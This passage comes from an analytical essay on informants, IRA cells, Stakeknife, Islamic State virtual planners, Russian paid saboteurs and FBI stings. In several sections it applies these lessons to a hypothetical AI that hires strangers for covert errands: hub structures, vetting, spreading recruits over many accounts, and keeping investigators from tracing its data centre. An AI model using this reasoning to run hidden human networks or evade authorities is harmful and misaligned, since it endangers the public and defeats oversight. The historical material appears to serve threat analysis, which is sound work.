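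The clearest effects came from informants near the top. In Tennessee the FBI developed a highly placed source in the United Klans and claimed that this let it control the Klan's growth there and discourage violence. It also credited high-level informants in Louisiana with bringing about the defeat of the most militant leaders in March 1966. In Florida, informants told ordinary members about a leader's misuse of funds and personal misconduct. The members removed him, and the state organisation slowly decayed. These cases suggest that one informant in a senior position can matter more than dozens among ordinary members. But they are the FBI's own accounts of its successes, written for the officials who oversaw it, so they may well leave out the failures.

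### What suspicion did

Suspicion among members can harm an organisation more than the informants themselves do. If the transcript records Adams correctly, Klansmen came to believe that half their members were informants. A Klansman who believed this would estimate a 94% chance that at least one of four accomplices was an informant. Adams's own figure was that 6% of members were informants, which would make the true chance 22%. Adams said such fear stopped the violence, but the FBI's papers record Klan terrorism in North Carolina as late as 1967, and prosecutions and federal marshals must also have deterred some people.

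Suspicion also makes an organisation attack its own members. In 1964 the FBI forged an informant's report in the handwriting of William Albertson, a senior Communist official in New York, and planted it where another party member would find it. Albertson was loyal and said so, but the party expelled him as an informer. Files released in the 1970s, after his death, revealed the forgery. The FBI had removed an experienced opponent without recruiting him. While the party's leaders were looking at Albertson, they probably had less attention for the real informants around them.

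The method can seriously harm the person accused. Albertson's party could only expel him, but a violent group might kill someone it took for an informant. The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) found that intelligence agencies had provoked groups into rivalries that might have ended in deaths. It also found that the FBI had investigated the Socialist Workers Party for more than three decades, although the bureau admitted the party had committed no crimes.

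If an AI recruited strangers who each had one errand and never met, they would have no comrades to distrust, so only the AI's suspicions would matter much. Authorities could still try to deceive the AI as they deceived the Communists, by planting false evidence that a genuine recruit was working for the police. An AI that fell for this would lose little if the recruit was one of many people willing to make phone calls for $25, but far more if the recruit was its only worker with a badge to a particular building.

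## Does dividing a network into cells protect it?

A cell is a small group whose members know one another but not the rest of the organisation, so an informant or a prisoner who talks can name only a few people. The Provisional IRA, which killed more people than any other group in the Northern Ireland conflict of 1968 to 1998, reorganised into cells in the late 1970s. At about the same time, the British Army recruited an informant who later worked in the IRA unit that hunted informants.

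### What the cells were meant to stop

In the early 1970s the IRA was organised like an army, with companies, battalions and brigades. *Operation Kenova Northern Ireland ‘Stakeknife’ Legacy Investigation* (Boutcher, 2024) describes this structure and the first moves away from it after 1972. (Jon Boutcher was the first head of Operation Kenova, an independent police investigation into the informant known as Stakeknife.) A company usually recruited from one neighbourhood, so its members knew each other well. By the mid-1970s the police could question suspects for up to seven days, and one person who talked could name the whole company.

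In December 1977 Irish police arrested the IRA's chief of staff, Seamus Twomey, and found a staff report that blamed long detentions for breaking members. It proposed cells of about four people, filled where possible with recruits whom the police didn't know. A quartermaster would keep control of the cells' weapons. That year the IRA also adopted a strategy called the Long War, which assumed that the campaign would last for many years, so it needed units that could lose members without exposing the rest of the organization.

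The cells still depended on people who dealt with many of them. A quartermaster knew which cells had asked for weapons and when, and a commander who approved attacks knew who would carry them out. The Internal Security Unit may have been the most exposed. According to Boutcher, it vetted new recruits, reviewed failed operations for signs of a leak and interrogated suspected informants, and it killed or punished those an IRA "court martial" found guilty.

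This work spanned multiple cells. Whoever vetted recruits could learn their names before any cell did. To find out why an attack had failed, the unit had to ask who had known about it in advance, so it collected facts the cells were supposed to keep apart. The IRA's manual also required the Army Council, the group's ruling body, to ratify death sentences, which brought the unit into contact with the leadership.

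### What Stakeknife could see

Stakeknife was the codename of the Army's informant in this unit. BBC News' *Stakeknife* identifies him as Freddie Scappaticci, as almost everyone does. Scappaticci always denied it, and he died in 2023 without being charged over anything he did in the conflict. Operation Kenova's *Kenova Final Report* (2025) doesn't confirm the name because the government refused permission, but it records that Scappaticci told his wife and another woman that he was Stakeknife. In the Northern Ireland Affairs Committee's *Operation Kenova* (2026), MPs called for him to be officially named.

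Kenova's investigators recovered 3,517 reports based on what Stakeknife told the Army, 377 of them from an 18-month period near the start. In his most active decade he met his Army handlers about once a week, and he could phone them day or night. Many of the reports covered trivial matters, such as who had been talking to whom in a bar. But such reports suggest that cells gave limited protection in a city like Belfast, where IRA members could still see one another in the street and overhear one another's conversations.

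He learned the most when the unit was investigating someone. In one case he reported several times in the months before a murder that the unit suspected the victim. In others he gave the date and time of a planned abduction, the address where the victim would be held and the names of the interrogators. He took part in several interrogations himself, and in one case he went to members of the Army Council for a decision to execute the victim. Police used his information to rescue one captive. In another case, though, he told his handlers about an abduction only after it had happened.

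It is less clear how much he knew about attacks the IRA was planning. Operation Kenova investigated crimes linked to the security unit, so its case summaries would naturally be mostly about abductions. By the 1990s his influence had declined, and by the end he was reporting more on politics than on operations.

The Army protected him with compartments of its own. His handlers worked from a separate office, which they called the Rat Hole. They gave him several code numbers so that nobody could piece together his identity from different reports, and they typed some of the most sensitive reports on a manual typewriter to keep them off the computer. The secrecy worked, in that the IRA never killed him, but it also kept reports from people who could have used them. Some reached the police intelligence branch marked not to be passed further down, and the detectives investigating the murders never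 saw them. A network divided into cells has a similar problem, because the person who needs a piece of information may be in a cell that doesn't have it.

### How many lives did he cost or save?

According to Operation Kenova's *Final Report*, a short summary, the prosecution files implicated Stakeknife in 14 murders and the abduction of 15 other people. The Irish Examiner's *Stakeknife* gives a larger figure of 101 murders and abductions, but that figure covers the whole security unit.

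In several of the 14 murder cases, Stakeknife had described his own part to his handlers. In one, the evidence was an intelligence report that Scappaticci was present at the early stages of an interrogation, and a witness who remembered what he had said about the killing. Prosecutors brought no charges in any of the Kenova cases. The Ministry of Defence said that most of the original records of Stakeknife's reporting had been destroyed, which made the surviving copies harder to use as evidence.

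Some members of the security forces believed that Stakeknife had saved hundreds of lives. Boutcher, whose team reviewed about 90% of the written reports, put the number between high single figures and low double figures. He also thought that keeping Stakeknife in place had probably led to more deaths than it prevented.

The Army's figure was higher because when an informant revealed where the IRA had hidden a bomb, the Army credited him with saving as many people as it estimated the bomb could have killed. But soldiers might have found the bomb anyway, or the IRA might never have used it.

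Boutcher's figure could be too low, because he counted only identifiable people whom the authorities had saved by warning them, moving them or intervening in some other way. That leaves out passers-by who would have died in explosions that never happened. The reports also rarely recorded how anyone used them. The number of lives lost because of Stakeknife is uncertain too, since the unit would surely have killed some of its victims without his help. Even so, the true number of lives saved could be several times Boutcher's estimate and still be well short of hundreds.

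Boutcher also has a more general argument, which doesn't depend on the records. If the authorities had used Stakeknife's warnings more than a handful of times, the IRA would have begun to suspect him. Cells make this problem worse for the authorities. If 50 people know about an attack and the police stop it, the IRA has 50 suspects, but if only five people know, it has five. So a cell can protect an organisation even after a plant has learned its secrets, because the authorities can't use many of those secrets without exposing the plant. (A later section considers whether they should ever let a crime go ahead for this reason.)

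Kenova established that the IRA unit searching for informants also accused some people who had never worked for the security forces. Some accusations came from rivalries within the IRA, and a few came from people who wanted to get rid of a lover's partner. The unit tortured its prisoners and sometimes falsely promised to stop if they confessed. Confessions obtained this way are almost useless for identifying informants, so the IRA could kill a loyal member and believe that it had stopped a leak.

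### Did informants cripple the IRA?

Writers on the conflict disagree about this. William Matchett, a former intelligence officer in the Northern Ireland police, argues in *Secret Victory* (2016) that intelligence beat the IRA and pushed it towards peace. The journalist Ed Moloney, in *A Secret History of the IRA* (2002), emphasises the *Eksund*, a ship that French customs officers stopped in 1987 with about 150 tons of Libyan weapons on board. He suspects a high-level informant betrayed it. The IRA had planned a major offensive with those weapons and lost the advantage of surprise because of the seizure.

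In *The Intelligence War against the IRA* (2020), the historian Thomas Leahy accepts that informants did real damage, particularly in Belfast, but argues that many rural units and the teams that attacked England were much harder to infiltrate. The IRA still set off huge bombs in the City of London in 1992 and 1993. Leahy argues that its leaders called a ceasefire in 1994 mainly because their party, Sinn Féin, was not winning enough votes while the violence continued.

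Both sides rely partly on people with a reputation to protect. Matchett is judging the work of his own department, and the former IRA members whose accounts Leahy uses have reason to deny that informants defeated them. The London bombings are better evidence, because nobody disputes that they happened. They show that informants had not crippled the IRA in England, though they don't show how many other attacks informants had prevented. The IRA had also landed several shipments of Libyan weapons before the *Eksund*, so any informants at the top either didn't know about those shipments or failed to stop them.

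Kenova's findings partly support the sceptics, since even an exceptionally well-placed informant seems to have saved few identifiable lives. But they don't settle the wider dispute, because an informant can also disrupt an organisation in ways that a count of lives saved doesn't measure.

The rural units also complicate the case for cells. The IRA in South Armagh, on the border with the Republic of Ireland, had a reputation for being especially hard to infiltrate, yet it largely kept its old battalion structure. Many of its members came from families that had known each other for generations, and they could escape across the border. Belfast had both cells and a lot of informants. The two places differed in many ways, and the IRA in Belfast may have needed cells because it already had so many informants, so the comparison is not a fair test. But it does suggest that close ties between members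 can protect an organisation at least as much as keeping members from knowing each other. An AI that hired strangers could not rely on such ties and could only keep its recruits from knowing each other.

### What can one plant reveal?

If the previous section's imaginary organisation of 1,200 people is completely open, everyone knows everyone else, so one plant can name the other 1,199. If its groups of five are separate cells, a plant who is an ordinary member can name four others. If it is a hub, where each recruit deals only with the handler and has never heard of the others, a plant can't name any other recruits.

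Cells protect their members less as the number of plants grows. A genuine member is exposed if any of the other four people in the cell is a plant. If plants are spread at random, the formula from the previous section gives the following shares of genuine members exposed.

| Structure | People one ordinary plant can name | Genuine members exposed if p = 6% | Genuine members exposed if p = 1/6 | Who could expose far more |
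|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open group | 1,199 | 100% | 100% | Nobody; any member can expose everyone |
| Cells of five | 4 | 22% | 52% | A quartermaster, a commander or a security investigator |
| Hub | 0 | 0% | 0% | The handler |

In real organisations, few open groups have members who can all name one another, and people in different cells may be related. But the pattern in the middle row fits what Kenova found. After the IRA murdered a man named John Bingham, Army handlers soon knew who had been involved, and one of the suspects was an Army informant. That informant would have endangered mainly the people he worked with, whereas Stakeknife endangered anyone the security unit investigated.

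A human handler could not run a large hub. The Army dedicated an office and a team to Stakeknife, but a less attentive handler who met two recruits every working day, and each of them once a week, could manage ten. An organisation of 1,200 would then need 120 handlers, plus people to supervise them and supply their recruits. This would soon recreate the middle layers that exposed the IRA.

An AI could hold thousands of conversations at once, so it could do without those layers. It could also work out why a job had failed by comparing what it had told each recruit, so it would not need a separate security unit. The authorities would then have no post like Stakeknife's to fill, and an infiltrator would see only his own tasks and payments and the account that sent the instructions.

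Suppose a plan needs ten errands, the AI gives each one to a different recruit, and 5% of its recruits are plants. The authorities would have about a 40% chance of learning of at least one errand, but only about a 9% chance of learning of two or more.

Physical work makes it harder to keep recruits apart. If one recruit leaves a parcel and another collects it, a plant who does either job can tell the police where to watch for the other. The AI could send the parcel by post, but that creates a delivery record. It could also hire someone else to move the parcel between drop-off and collection, but that person might be a plant too.

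The larger weakness is the AI that runs the network. It has to keep some record of who its recruits are, how to reach them and what it has asked them to do, and anyone who obtains that record can expose the whole network. An infiltrator probably can't get the record, but he can show investigators which account the AI writes to him from. If the AI uses the same account for all its recruits, a court order to the company that hosts the account could identify every one of them.

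The AI could reduce this risk by using many accounts. If 50 recruits share each account, one infiltrator leads investigators to the other 49, so the number of recruits per account matters just as cell size does. Giving each recruit a separate account would protect the network most, but the AI would need thousands of accounts and might have to pay people to pass identity checks for some of them. Those people would know which accounts they had opened, much as a quartermaster knew which cells he had armed.

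If something seems wrong, recruits in a hub can also ask only the account they deal with, and if the police have taken it over, the police will answer. An IRA member who received a strange order could ask people he had known for years whether it was genuine.

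## Were recruiters who worked only online easier to infiltrate?

The IRA's security unit could question a suspect in person. Two later kinds of recruiter gave up that option. From about 2014, Islamic State members in Syria, whom analysts came to call virtual planners, used encrypted messages to direct attackers in Europe and the United States without meeting them. Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has hired low-level agents across Europe for arson, vandalism and spying. CNA's *Quantity Has a Quality All of Its Own* (2025) likens the Russian method to Islamist recruitment because both find vulnerable people through encrypted channels and offer them money or a cause. An AI that hired strangers would work in much the same way.

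### Attacks directed from Syria

The Islamic State turned to virtual planners because border controls in Turkey and military pressure had made it hard to send trained fighters home to attack the West, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *“Virtual Planners” in the Arsenal of Islamic State External Operations* (2018). About a dozen English speakers in Raqqa, whom the FBI nicknamed the Legion, looked for sympathisers in the United States. Their most prominent member was Junaid Hussain, a British former hacker. Abu Sa'ad al-Sudani, who called himself Abu Isa al-Amriki online, worked closely with the group. Rachid Kassim directed plots in France through a Telegram channel.

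*The Threat to the United States from the Islamic State's Virtual Entrepreneurs* (Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens, 2017) reconstructs the American cases from court records and interviews. A sympathiser would typically find a planner in public, on Twitter or through an Islamic State document, and the two would then move to an encrypted app. Some recruits wanted to travel to Syria or Libya. The planner would persuade them to attack at home instead, suggest a target and ask for a video that the Islamic State could publish. Hussain gave Munir Abdulkader, a young man in Ohio, the name and address of an American soldier to kidnap and kill on camera. But planners more often encouraged people than planned anything for them, and some sympathisers contacted Hussain only to ask for his blessing.

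The Islamic State inspired 38 plots and attacks in the United States between March 2014 and March 2017, and a planner had been in touch with the plotters in at least eight of them (21%). The share was higher in Europe, where Nesser, Stenersen and Oftedal (2016), in *Jihadi Terrorism in Europe*, found online instruction in 19 of 38 plots (50%) between 2014 and October 2016. Kassim may have organised more than half of the 17 plots that the French authorities foiled in 2016.

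The only people killed in the American plots were three of the attackers. Some plots in Europe succeeded, including one in which two teenagers murdered an 85-year-old priest in northern France.

### One plotter and three informants

Emanuel Lutchman, a 25-year-old in Rochester, New York, contacted al-Sudani in December 2015. He wanted to join the Islamic State in Libya. Al-Sudani told him he would first have to prove himself with an attack in the United States, and promised to vouch for him afterwards. He proposed New Year's Eve, when there would be crowds. When Lutchman began to have doubts, his handler listened patiently and reassured him, according to a New York Times report quoted in Mosaic's *Islamic State’s Remote-Control Terrorists* (2017).

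Lutchman had praised the Islamic State openly online, and the FBI had noticed. By late December he had three accomplices, all of them FBI informants. On December 28 he chose a restaurant where they would take hostages and kill them with a machete. He had no money, so the informants gave him $40 for the machete, ski masks and other supplies. Two days later he recorded the video that al-Sudani wanted, and the FBI arrested him. (A later section considers whether people like Lutchman would get that far without informants.)

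Three of the four people in this group were plants, but to Al-Sudani in Syria the plot would have seemed to be on schedule. He could read Lutchman's messages and watch his video, but both would have looked the same if the accomplices had been genuine. He had nobody in Rochester to check on them. He had known Lutchman for less than a month and was relying on Lutchman's judgement of the other three.

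A few months later al-Sudani introduced one of his American contacts, Mohamed Bailor Jalloh, to another, without realizing that the second was an FBI informant. He hoped that the two would plan an attack together. Jalloh was a former member of the National Guard in Virginia, and al-Sudani had already arranged for $700 to reach him through a relative in Sierra Leone. Jalloh probably trusted the informant more than he would have trusted a stranger, because the introduction came from the Islamic State. The FBI arrested Jalloh in July 2016 after he tried to buy a gun.

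### How many of the plots contained a plant?

In at least five of the eight American plots, an informant or undercover officer was in contact with the plotters.

| Plotters | Planner | Plant in contact with them | What else exposed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munir Abdulkader, Ohio | Hussain | An informant, who also wrote to Hussain | Frequent posts on Twitter |
| Usaamah Rahim and two others, New England | Hussain | None known | Their contact with Hussain |
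| Munther Saleh and Fareed Mumuni, New York | Hussain | None known inside the plot | A tip from an informant who had talked to one of the plotters |
| Justin Sullivan, North Carolina | Hussain | An undercover officer | His father's call to the police |
| Jalil Aziz, Pennsylvania | Hussain and Reyaad Khan | None known | Unclear |
| The attackers at Garland, Texas | Hussain and a contact in Somalia | An undercover officer | Nothing that stopped the attack |
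| Emanuel Lutchman, New York | Al-Sudani | Three informants | Posts praising the Islamic State |
| Mohamed Bailor Jalloh, Virginia | Al-Sudani | An informant whom al-Sudani introduced | Unclear |

Aziz arguably doesn't belong in the table, since he mainly put other people in touch with planners. Without him the count is five out of seven.

In several of these cases, the infiltrator arrived after something else had exposed the recruit. Sullivan's father called the police because his son was destroying Buddha statues, and the undercover officer approached Sullivan later. Encryption hid what a planner and a recruit wrote to each other, but they first had to meet somewhere that strangers could find, and the FBI could look there too. The Intercept's *Undercover FBI Agents Swarm the Internet Seeking Contact With Terrorists* (2017) reported that the bureau had so many people online that it sometimes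 ended up investigating its own.

Informants could also meet recruits in person, which no planner in Syria could do. Abdulkader's informant went with him to a shop to look at knives. Hussain, who was writing to both of them, apparently never suspected that the informant worked for the FBI.

Five out of eight is 63%, a high rate for such small groups. Adams's estimate for the Klan implied only a 22% chance of an informant among four random members. But this comparison makes the planners look easier to infiltrate than they were, because the FBI chose whom to approach, and a plot it infiltrated was more likely to reach court and so be counted. A recruit who lost interest and told nobody would not be counted.

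It would also help to know how many of the other 30 American plots, in which no planner took part, had an infiltrator. If the share was similar, then public support for the Islamic State exposed these men, and having a remote handler made little difference.

The planners seem to have expected arrests. Hussain advised Rahim to buy knives in case federal agents came for him, and al-Sudani told Lutchman to carry a weapon at all times for the same reason. Rahim died when he threatened officers with a knife. Mumuni stabbed an FBI agent, who was saved by his body armour. The planners couldn't reliably keep the police away from their recruits, so they tried to get the recruits to attack the officers who came to arrest them.

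### A weapons cache near Paris

An infiltrator who knows nobody else in a plot can still expose the others by supplying something they need. In 2016 an officer of France's domestic intelligence service, codenamed Ulysse, got into an encrypted Telegram group and made contact with an Islamic State commander in Syria. The commander wanted four Kalashnikovs and other munitions, and Ulysse said he could get them. SecurityWeek's *France Tries Three for Attack Plot After Cyber Infiltration* reports that the commander had €13,300 in cash left for Ulysse on a grave in a Paris cemetery. Ulysse told the commander the weapons were in a forest north of the city, where French intelligence had installed cameras.

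French intelligence then learned that two Frenchmen had returned from the border between Turkey and Syria. Police arrested them and found a USB stick with the encrypted coordinates of the weapons cache. Another message led to a Moroccan, whose phone showed that he had twice tried to find the weapons. Courts sentenced the three men to between 22 and 30 years in prison, according to VOA's *Two Men Get Lengthy Jail Terms in Foiled Attack Plot in France*.

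These arrests cannot be credited to the plant or the electronic evidence alone. Ulysse created the cache and gave its location to the commander, but other intelligence led police to the men, and the USB stick and the phone tied them to the plot.

### Russia's paid recruits

Islamic State planners mostly offered recruits a cause. HSToday describes the case of Mohamed Elshinawy, of Baltimore, as the only known one in which the group sent thousands of dollars to someone in the United States for an attack. Russia mostly pays its recruits. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, counts 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026 and identifies 172 people involved in them. About 95% had no formal connection to Russian intelligence, 44 had criminal records, and 11 were under 18. Only 26 clearly supported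 the Kremlin, and nearly all of those were paid too.

Recruits often started with a simple task for very little money, then moved on to bigger tasks for higher pay. About half travelled to the target country for the job and left straight afterwards, and most of them were paid a few hundred euros.

Journalists found it easy to get an offer from an online recruiter. For OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), reporters from several outlets invented Valeri Ivanov, a 26-year-old Estonian who wanted to earn some extra money. They gave him a family, hobbies, a social media account and a fake scan of an identity document. Posing as Ivanov, they wrote to a Telegram account that had advertised to the 550,000 subscribers of a channel associated with the Wagner mercenary group. The recruiter asked for his name, date of birth, location, proof of identity and military experience, then offered $10,000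 for destroying military equipment and the same for a murder.

Officials from four security agencies said the conversation closely resembled real cases. But nobody has linked this account to an attack, and the reporters stopped before doing anything for it. The recruiter had asked Ivanov to send a video of himself practising with a petrol bomb, which would have been a harder test than the questions.

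Gradually giving recruits more serious jobs can also test whether they are plants. An undercover officer could put up posters or photograph a railway but could hardly burn down a warehouse, so a recruit who keeps accepting more serious jobs is less likely to be a plant. Informants are harder to catch this way because some, like Rowe and Stakeknife, have taken part in their group's crimes.

An infiltrator who got through would usually learn little. Hans-Jakob Schindler, a terrorism expert quoted in Counter Extremism Project's *Low-level agents in Germany* (2025), says that Russia's low-level agents serve a single purpose and understand little about Russian intelligence in Europe. A German security official told the OCCRP reporters that many don't know whether they work for a secret service or a criminal gang. Schuurman (2026), in *Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe*,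 analysed 145 agents and found that their networks were strongly hierarchical, with handlers and intermediaries between the agents and the intelligence officers. However, the officers were sometimes careless and left direct links for investigators to find.

Recruits are less isolated from one another than online recruitment suggests. Roughly 90% of the people in ICCT's data acted with at least one other person. In September 2024, two pairs of men tried to set fire to equipment at a Lithuanian company that supplied Ukraine. Russian military intelligence also used a Colombian intermediary in Spain and sent a Cuban to assess the damage. Sending the Cuban let the organisers check whether the arsonists had done their job, but it also meant there was another person for the police to find.

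### How investigators find them

ICCT doesn't sort its cases by how the authorities solved them. In its examples, a surveillance camera in Paris recorded a man sticking pro-Russian posters on the Arc de Triomphe, and a joint Romanian and Polish operation stopped a plan to post incendiary parcels to Bucharest. Estonia's security service told OCCRP that it monitors Telegram, especially the most active users. ICCT doesn't credit a plant with any of the arrests it describes, but plants may still have been involved, because a prosecutor can often convict someone with a phone or a recording without mentioning the informant who led the police to it.

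Nobody knows what share of recruits the authorities catch. Of the 41 incidents that ICCT added in its latest update, 29 had happened before its previous report but came to light only later, usually because an investigation had ended or new evidence had emerged. Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025, but ICCT attributes only 15 German incidents to Russia over all four years. Some of the 320 may have had nothing to do with Russia, but it is hard to say how many because the perpetrators are rarely identified.

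Missing recruits also make it harder to settle whether low-level agents are disposable. The Moscow Times opinion article *Dismissing Russian Agents as Disposable Misses How Espionage Works* (2026) argues that Russian services hope their recruits will progress to more valuable work, as some Soviet recruits did. Its example is Dylan Earl, whom the Russians used more than once and whose group burned down a London warehouse that held equipment for Ukraine. Schuurman's data support this view, since more than a third of the agents he studied took part in several operations and more than a quarter worked in several countries.

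But the police have more chances to identify agents who do several jobs. Suppose that 800 agents do one job each and 200 do three, and that the police have a 20% chance of tracing an agent from any one job. They would identify 160 of the agents who did one job and about 98 of those who did three (200 × (1 − 0.8^3)). Agents who did three jobs would make up 38% of the identified agents but only 20% of all agents. An agent whom the police catch after one job counts as disposable even if his handler had planned more for him, which creates a bias in the other direction. Schuurman's finding therefore shows that Russia reuses agents, but not how often.

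### Does it pay to accept the losses?

Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian defence institute, described mass recruitment over social media to OCCRP as "trash fishing". Few attempts succeed, he said, but they cost almost nothing. The recruiter who wrote to Ivanov promised to pay only after the job was done, so if a recruit had disappeared or gone to the police, the recruiter would have lost only the time he spent on the conversation.

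Recruiters can also give a failed job to someone else. In one of ICCT's cases, a disposable agent failed to burn down a house, so his Russian handlers offered a bounty for the arson in a white supremacist Telegram group, falsely claiming that people of colour lived there. Other Russian-backed channels posed as British right-wing extremists and offered £100 for videos of vandalism against mosques. A recruiter who advertises this way barely needs to know who his recruits are. An officer who answered the advertisement might learn only which account had posted it and how that account paid.

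Whether this works better than careful vetting depends on how much damage a failed recruit does to the recruiter. Let c be the cost of finding and vetting one recruit, s the chance that the recruit does the job, and L the damage to the recruiter when a recruit fails. A recruiter needs 1/s recruits on average for each success, and all but one of them fail. Excluding payment for the job, the average cost per success, including damage from failures, is c/s + L(1 − s)/s.

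In an invented example, an unvetted recruit costs $50 to find and succeeds 5% of the time, while a vetted recruit costs $550 and succeeds 20% of the time. If each failure does L dollars of damage, each success costs $1,000 + 19L without vetting and $2,750 + 4L with it. Skipping the vetting is cheaper as long as L is less than about $117.

A failed plot may do Russia very little damage, because European police can't arrest the officers in Moscow. It may sometimes even help. A spokeswoman for Estonia's security service said that Russia aims to make society panic and doubt the state, and doesn't measure success by how much property burns. News of a foiled plot could partly serve that aim. The Islamic State could replace a lost recruit as easily as Russia could, but perhaps not a lost planner. Hussain died in an American air strike in August 2015 and al-Sudani the following year, and in 2017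 Hughes and Meleagrou-Hitchens still couldn't tell whether anyone would replace them.

Russia now seems to want more than cheap recruits can deliver. Poland's Internal Security Agency reported in May 2026 that Russia had relied mainly on one-time agents recruited online in 2023, but had put more effort into complex sabotage cells in 2024 and 2025. These cells draw on organised crime, and Russia prefers to staff them with former soldiers, police officers and mercenaries. It also trains more people on its own territory. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells* adds that Poland opened 69 espionage investigations in 2024 and 2025, as many as from 1991 to 2023, and that 62 people have been arrested.

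The rise in investigations might mean more spying, more policing or both. The arrests don't prove that cheap recruitment failed, because Russia may have turned to professional cells simply to do greater damage. In November 2025, for example, three Ukrainians blew up a railway line in eastern Poland and escaped to Belarus. One of them had reportedly worked with Russian intelligence for some time. Most of the people in ICCT's data from the same period were still ordinary people working for money, so the professional cells seem to be adding to the cheap recruits, not yet replacing them. A plant would probably find the cells harder to enter, since a closed criminal group doesn't take on strangers who answer an advertisement.

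An AI could copy the cheap method more easily than the professional one, because it could write to thousands of people for very little money but would have no training camps or long-standing contacts in organised crime. It might also have more to lose from each failure than an officer in Moscow. Its computers could be in a data centre whose owner would switch them off if the police asked. If a single recruit's messages could lead investigators there, L would be far above $117, and the AI would have good reason to vet its recruits.

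## Could authorities pose as the recruiter?

Even if an AI vetted its recruits carefully, they would have little way to check who was recruiting them. People who work for a remote recruiter deal with an account, and if a police officer is writing from it, they may not find out until they are arrested. The FBI has deceived Islamic State supporters this way for more than a decade, and British officers did the same in 2024 to a man who wanted to spy for Russia.

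In the cases described here, the officers reached the recruit before any real handler did. This is much easier than replacing a handler the recruit already knows, because the recruit has no real handler to compare the officers with.

### How an FBI sting runs

A sting often starts with something the suspect has said in public. In May 2026, Jessica Bowie, a 35-year-old from Albany, New York, told several people on social media that she had sworn allegiance to the Islamic State, according to the criminal complaint summarised in Long War Journal's *Albany woman charged with plotting to attack New York Capitol* (2026). From about July 16 she exchanged encrypted messages with an FBI informant who posed as a facilitator for the group. She also met FBI sources in person and allegedly told them that she wanted to bomb the state Capitol while the senators were meeting. The FBI arrested her about five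 weeks after the messages began, once she had bought materials for the attack. *FBI Foils Alleged ISIS-Inspired Plot to Bomb N.Y. State Capitol* reports that officials had no evidence that she had direct ties to the real Islamic State.

In some stings, the FBI supplies the weapon. The Intercept's *FBI Stings Zero In on ISIS Sympathizers* (2017) describes how agents found the Facebook page of Alexander Ciccolo, who had posted a photograph of what appeared to be a dead American soldier and thanked the Islamic State. An informant contacted him and offered him guns. Ciccolo collected the guns on July 4, 2015, and agents arrested him.

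Prosecutors usually charge people like Bowie with attempting or conspiring to give "material support" to a foreign terrorist organisation. The charge suits this kind of operation because someone can be guilty of an attempt even if the money or help reaches only the FBI.

The case against Bisaam Ghafoor, Elias Shamsaldeen and Bereen Dzayee took much longer to build. In March 2025 a tip led the FBI to an account whose user had pledged allegiance to the Islamic State, and agents traced it to Ghafoor, a 21-year-old in Kansas. The same tipster pointed them to Shamsaldeen, in California. In January 2026 agents identified Dzayee, a former US Navy sailor. KSHB's *Leawood man among 3 arrested on charges of providing support to ISIS* (2026) reports, citing court documents, that an informant had been talking to members of the group since May 2025, claiming to be an active member of the Islamic State.

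A year after the first contact, the informant asked Ghafoor and Dzayee whether they wanted to help the Islamic State attack American troops with drones. The group spent several days looking for ways to send cryptocurrency without getting caught. Ghafoor then met an undercover FBI employee at a mosque in Kansas City and handed over $250 in an envelope sealed with wax. Shamsaldeen drove more than 90 miles to a cryptocurrency machine at a petrol station, and eventually sent $1,590 through a payment app to an account that the FBI controlled, according to IBTimes UK's *Three Americans Charged With Funding ISIS To Kill US Soldiers With Drones* (2026). Their precautions could not hide the payments from the FBI because the FBI was receiving them.

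Ghafoor had said it would be "sick" if his name appeared on one of the drones. The informant later sent him a photograph of a rocket-propelled grenade with his name on it in Arabic. Ghafoor acknowledged that paying was treason and said he wanted to go on, according to Military Times' *Former sailor charged with attempting to finance ISIS attack on US troops* (2026). The FBI arrested all three men on June 5, 2026. These are prosecutors' allegations, and the published accounts differ on a point that could matter in court. Military Times dates the payments from March, which would put some of them before the informant's request in May. (A later section considers whether stings catch dangerous people or create them.)

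### How many prosecutions involve a plant?

Two American universities have counted this. *Case by Case* (2016), from the Center on National Security at Fordham Law School, covers 101 people. Prosecutors charged 94 of them, and the other seven, including the planner Junaid Hussain, died without facing charges. The Program on Extremism at George Washington University counts only people who were charged. Its running totals appear in *The Islamic State in America* (2017), *Islamic State in America* (2020) and *GW Extremism Tracker* (2023).

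| Dataset | Period | People | Share with an informant or undercover officer | About how many people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fordham | March 2014 to June 2016 | 101 | 59% | 60 |
| George Washington | March 2014 to May 2017 | 125 | 58% | 73 |
| George Washington | March 2014 to June 2020 | 208 | 58% | 121 |
| George Washington | March 2014 to June 2023 | 247 | 56% | 138 |

The share was higher, at 71%, among the people in Fordham's data whom investigators accused of plotting attacks inside the United States. It may also have risen for a while. Karen Greenberg, who directs the Fordham centre, told PBS News Hour in September 2017 that she thought over 80% of that year's 17 indictments were FBI stings. George Washington's cumulative share was still 58% three years later, so either the rise didn't last or the two universities count differently. *Homegrown* (Hughes, Vitro and colleagues, 2026)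 reports that 272 people had been charged by the end of 2025. If the share has stayed at 56%, about 150 of them dealt with an informant or undercover officer.

Fewer than that will have dealt with someone posing as the recruiter, because the total also includes cases like Emanuel Lutchman's, in which three informants pretended to be his accomplices. Fordham also counts each accused person as a separate case, so a single informant in a group chat can account for three cases. On the other hand, it could count only the informants and officers whose involvement was publicly known, and there may have been others.

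The figures can't show how often the deception works, because they leave out anyone who became suspicious and stopped replying. When Fordham had counted 101 cases, the FBI's director said more than 900 investigations were open. Nobody outside the bureau can tell how many of the people under investigation had received a message from someone posing as an Islamic State member and ignored it.

Posing as a handler also doesn't work against someone who doesn't want one. ISD's *Islamic State group activity in the US in 2025* (2026) counts two attacks by Islamic State supporters in 2025, the first in eight years. It concludes that the main threat in Western countries comes from people the group inspires but does not control. An AI's recruits would be different, since they would do only what someone told them.

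### A volunteer for Russia

In March 2024 Howard Phillips, a semi-retired insolvency worker from Essex, sent identical letters under a false name to the embassies of Russia, China and Iran, offering useful information. Radio Royal's *Briton who volunteered as spy for Russia jailed* reports that his bank balance fell from about £25,000 to under £400 in just over a year, and that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, intercepted his letters.

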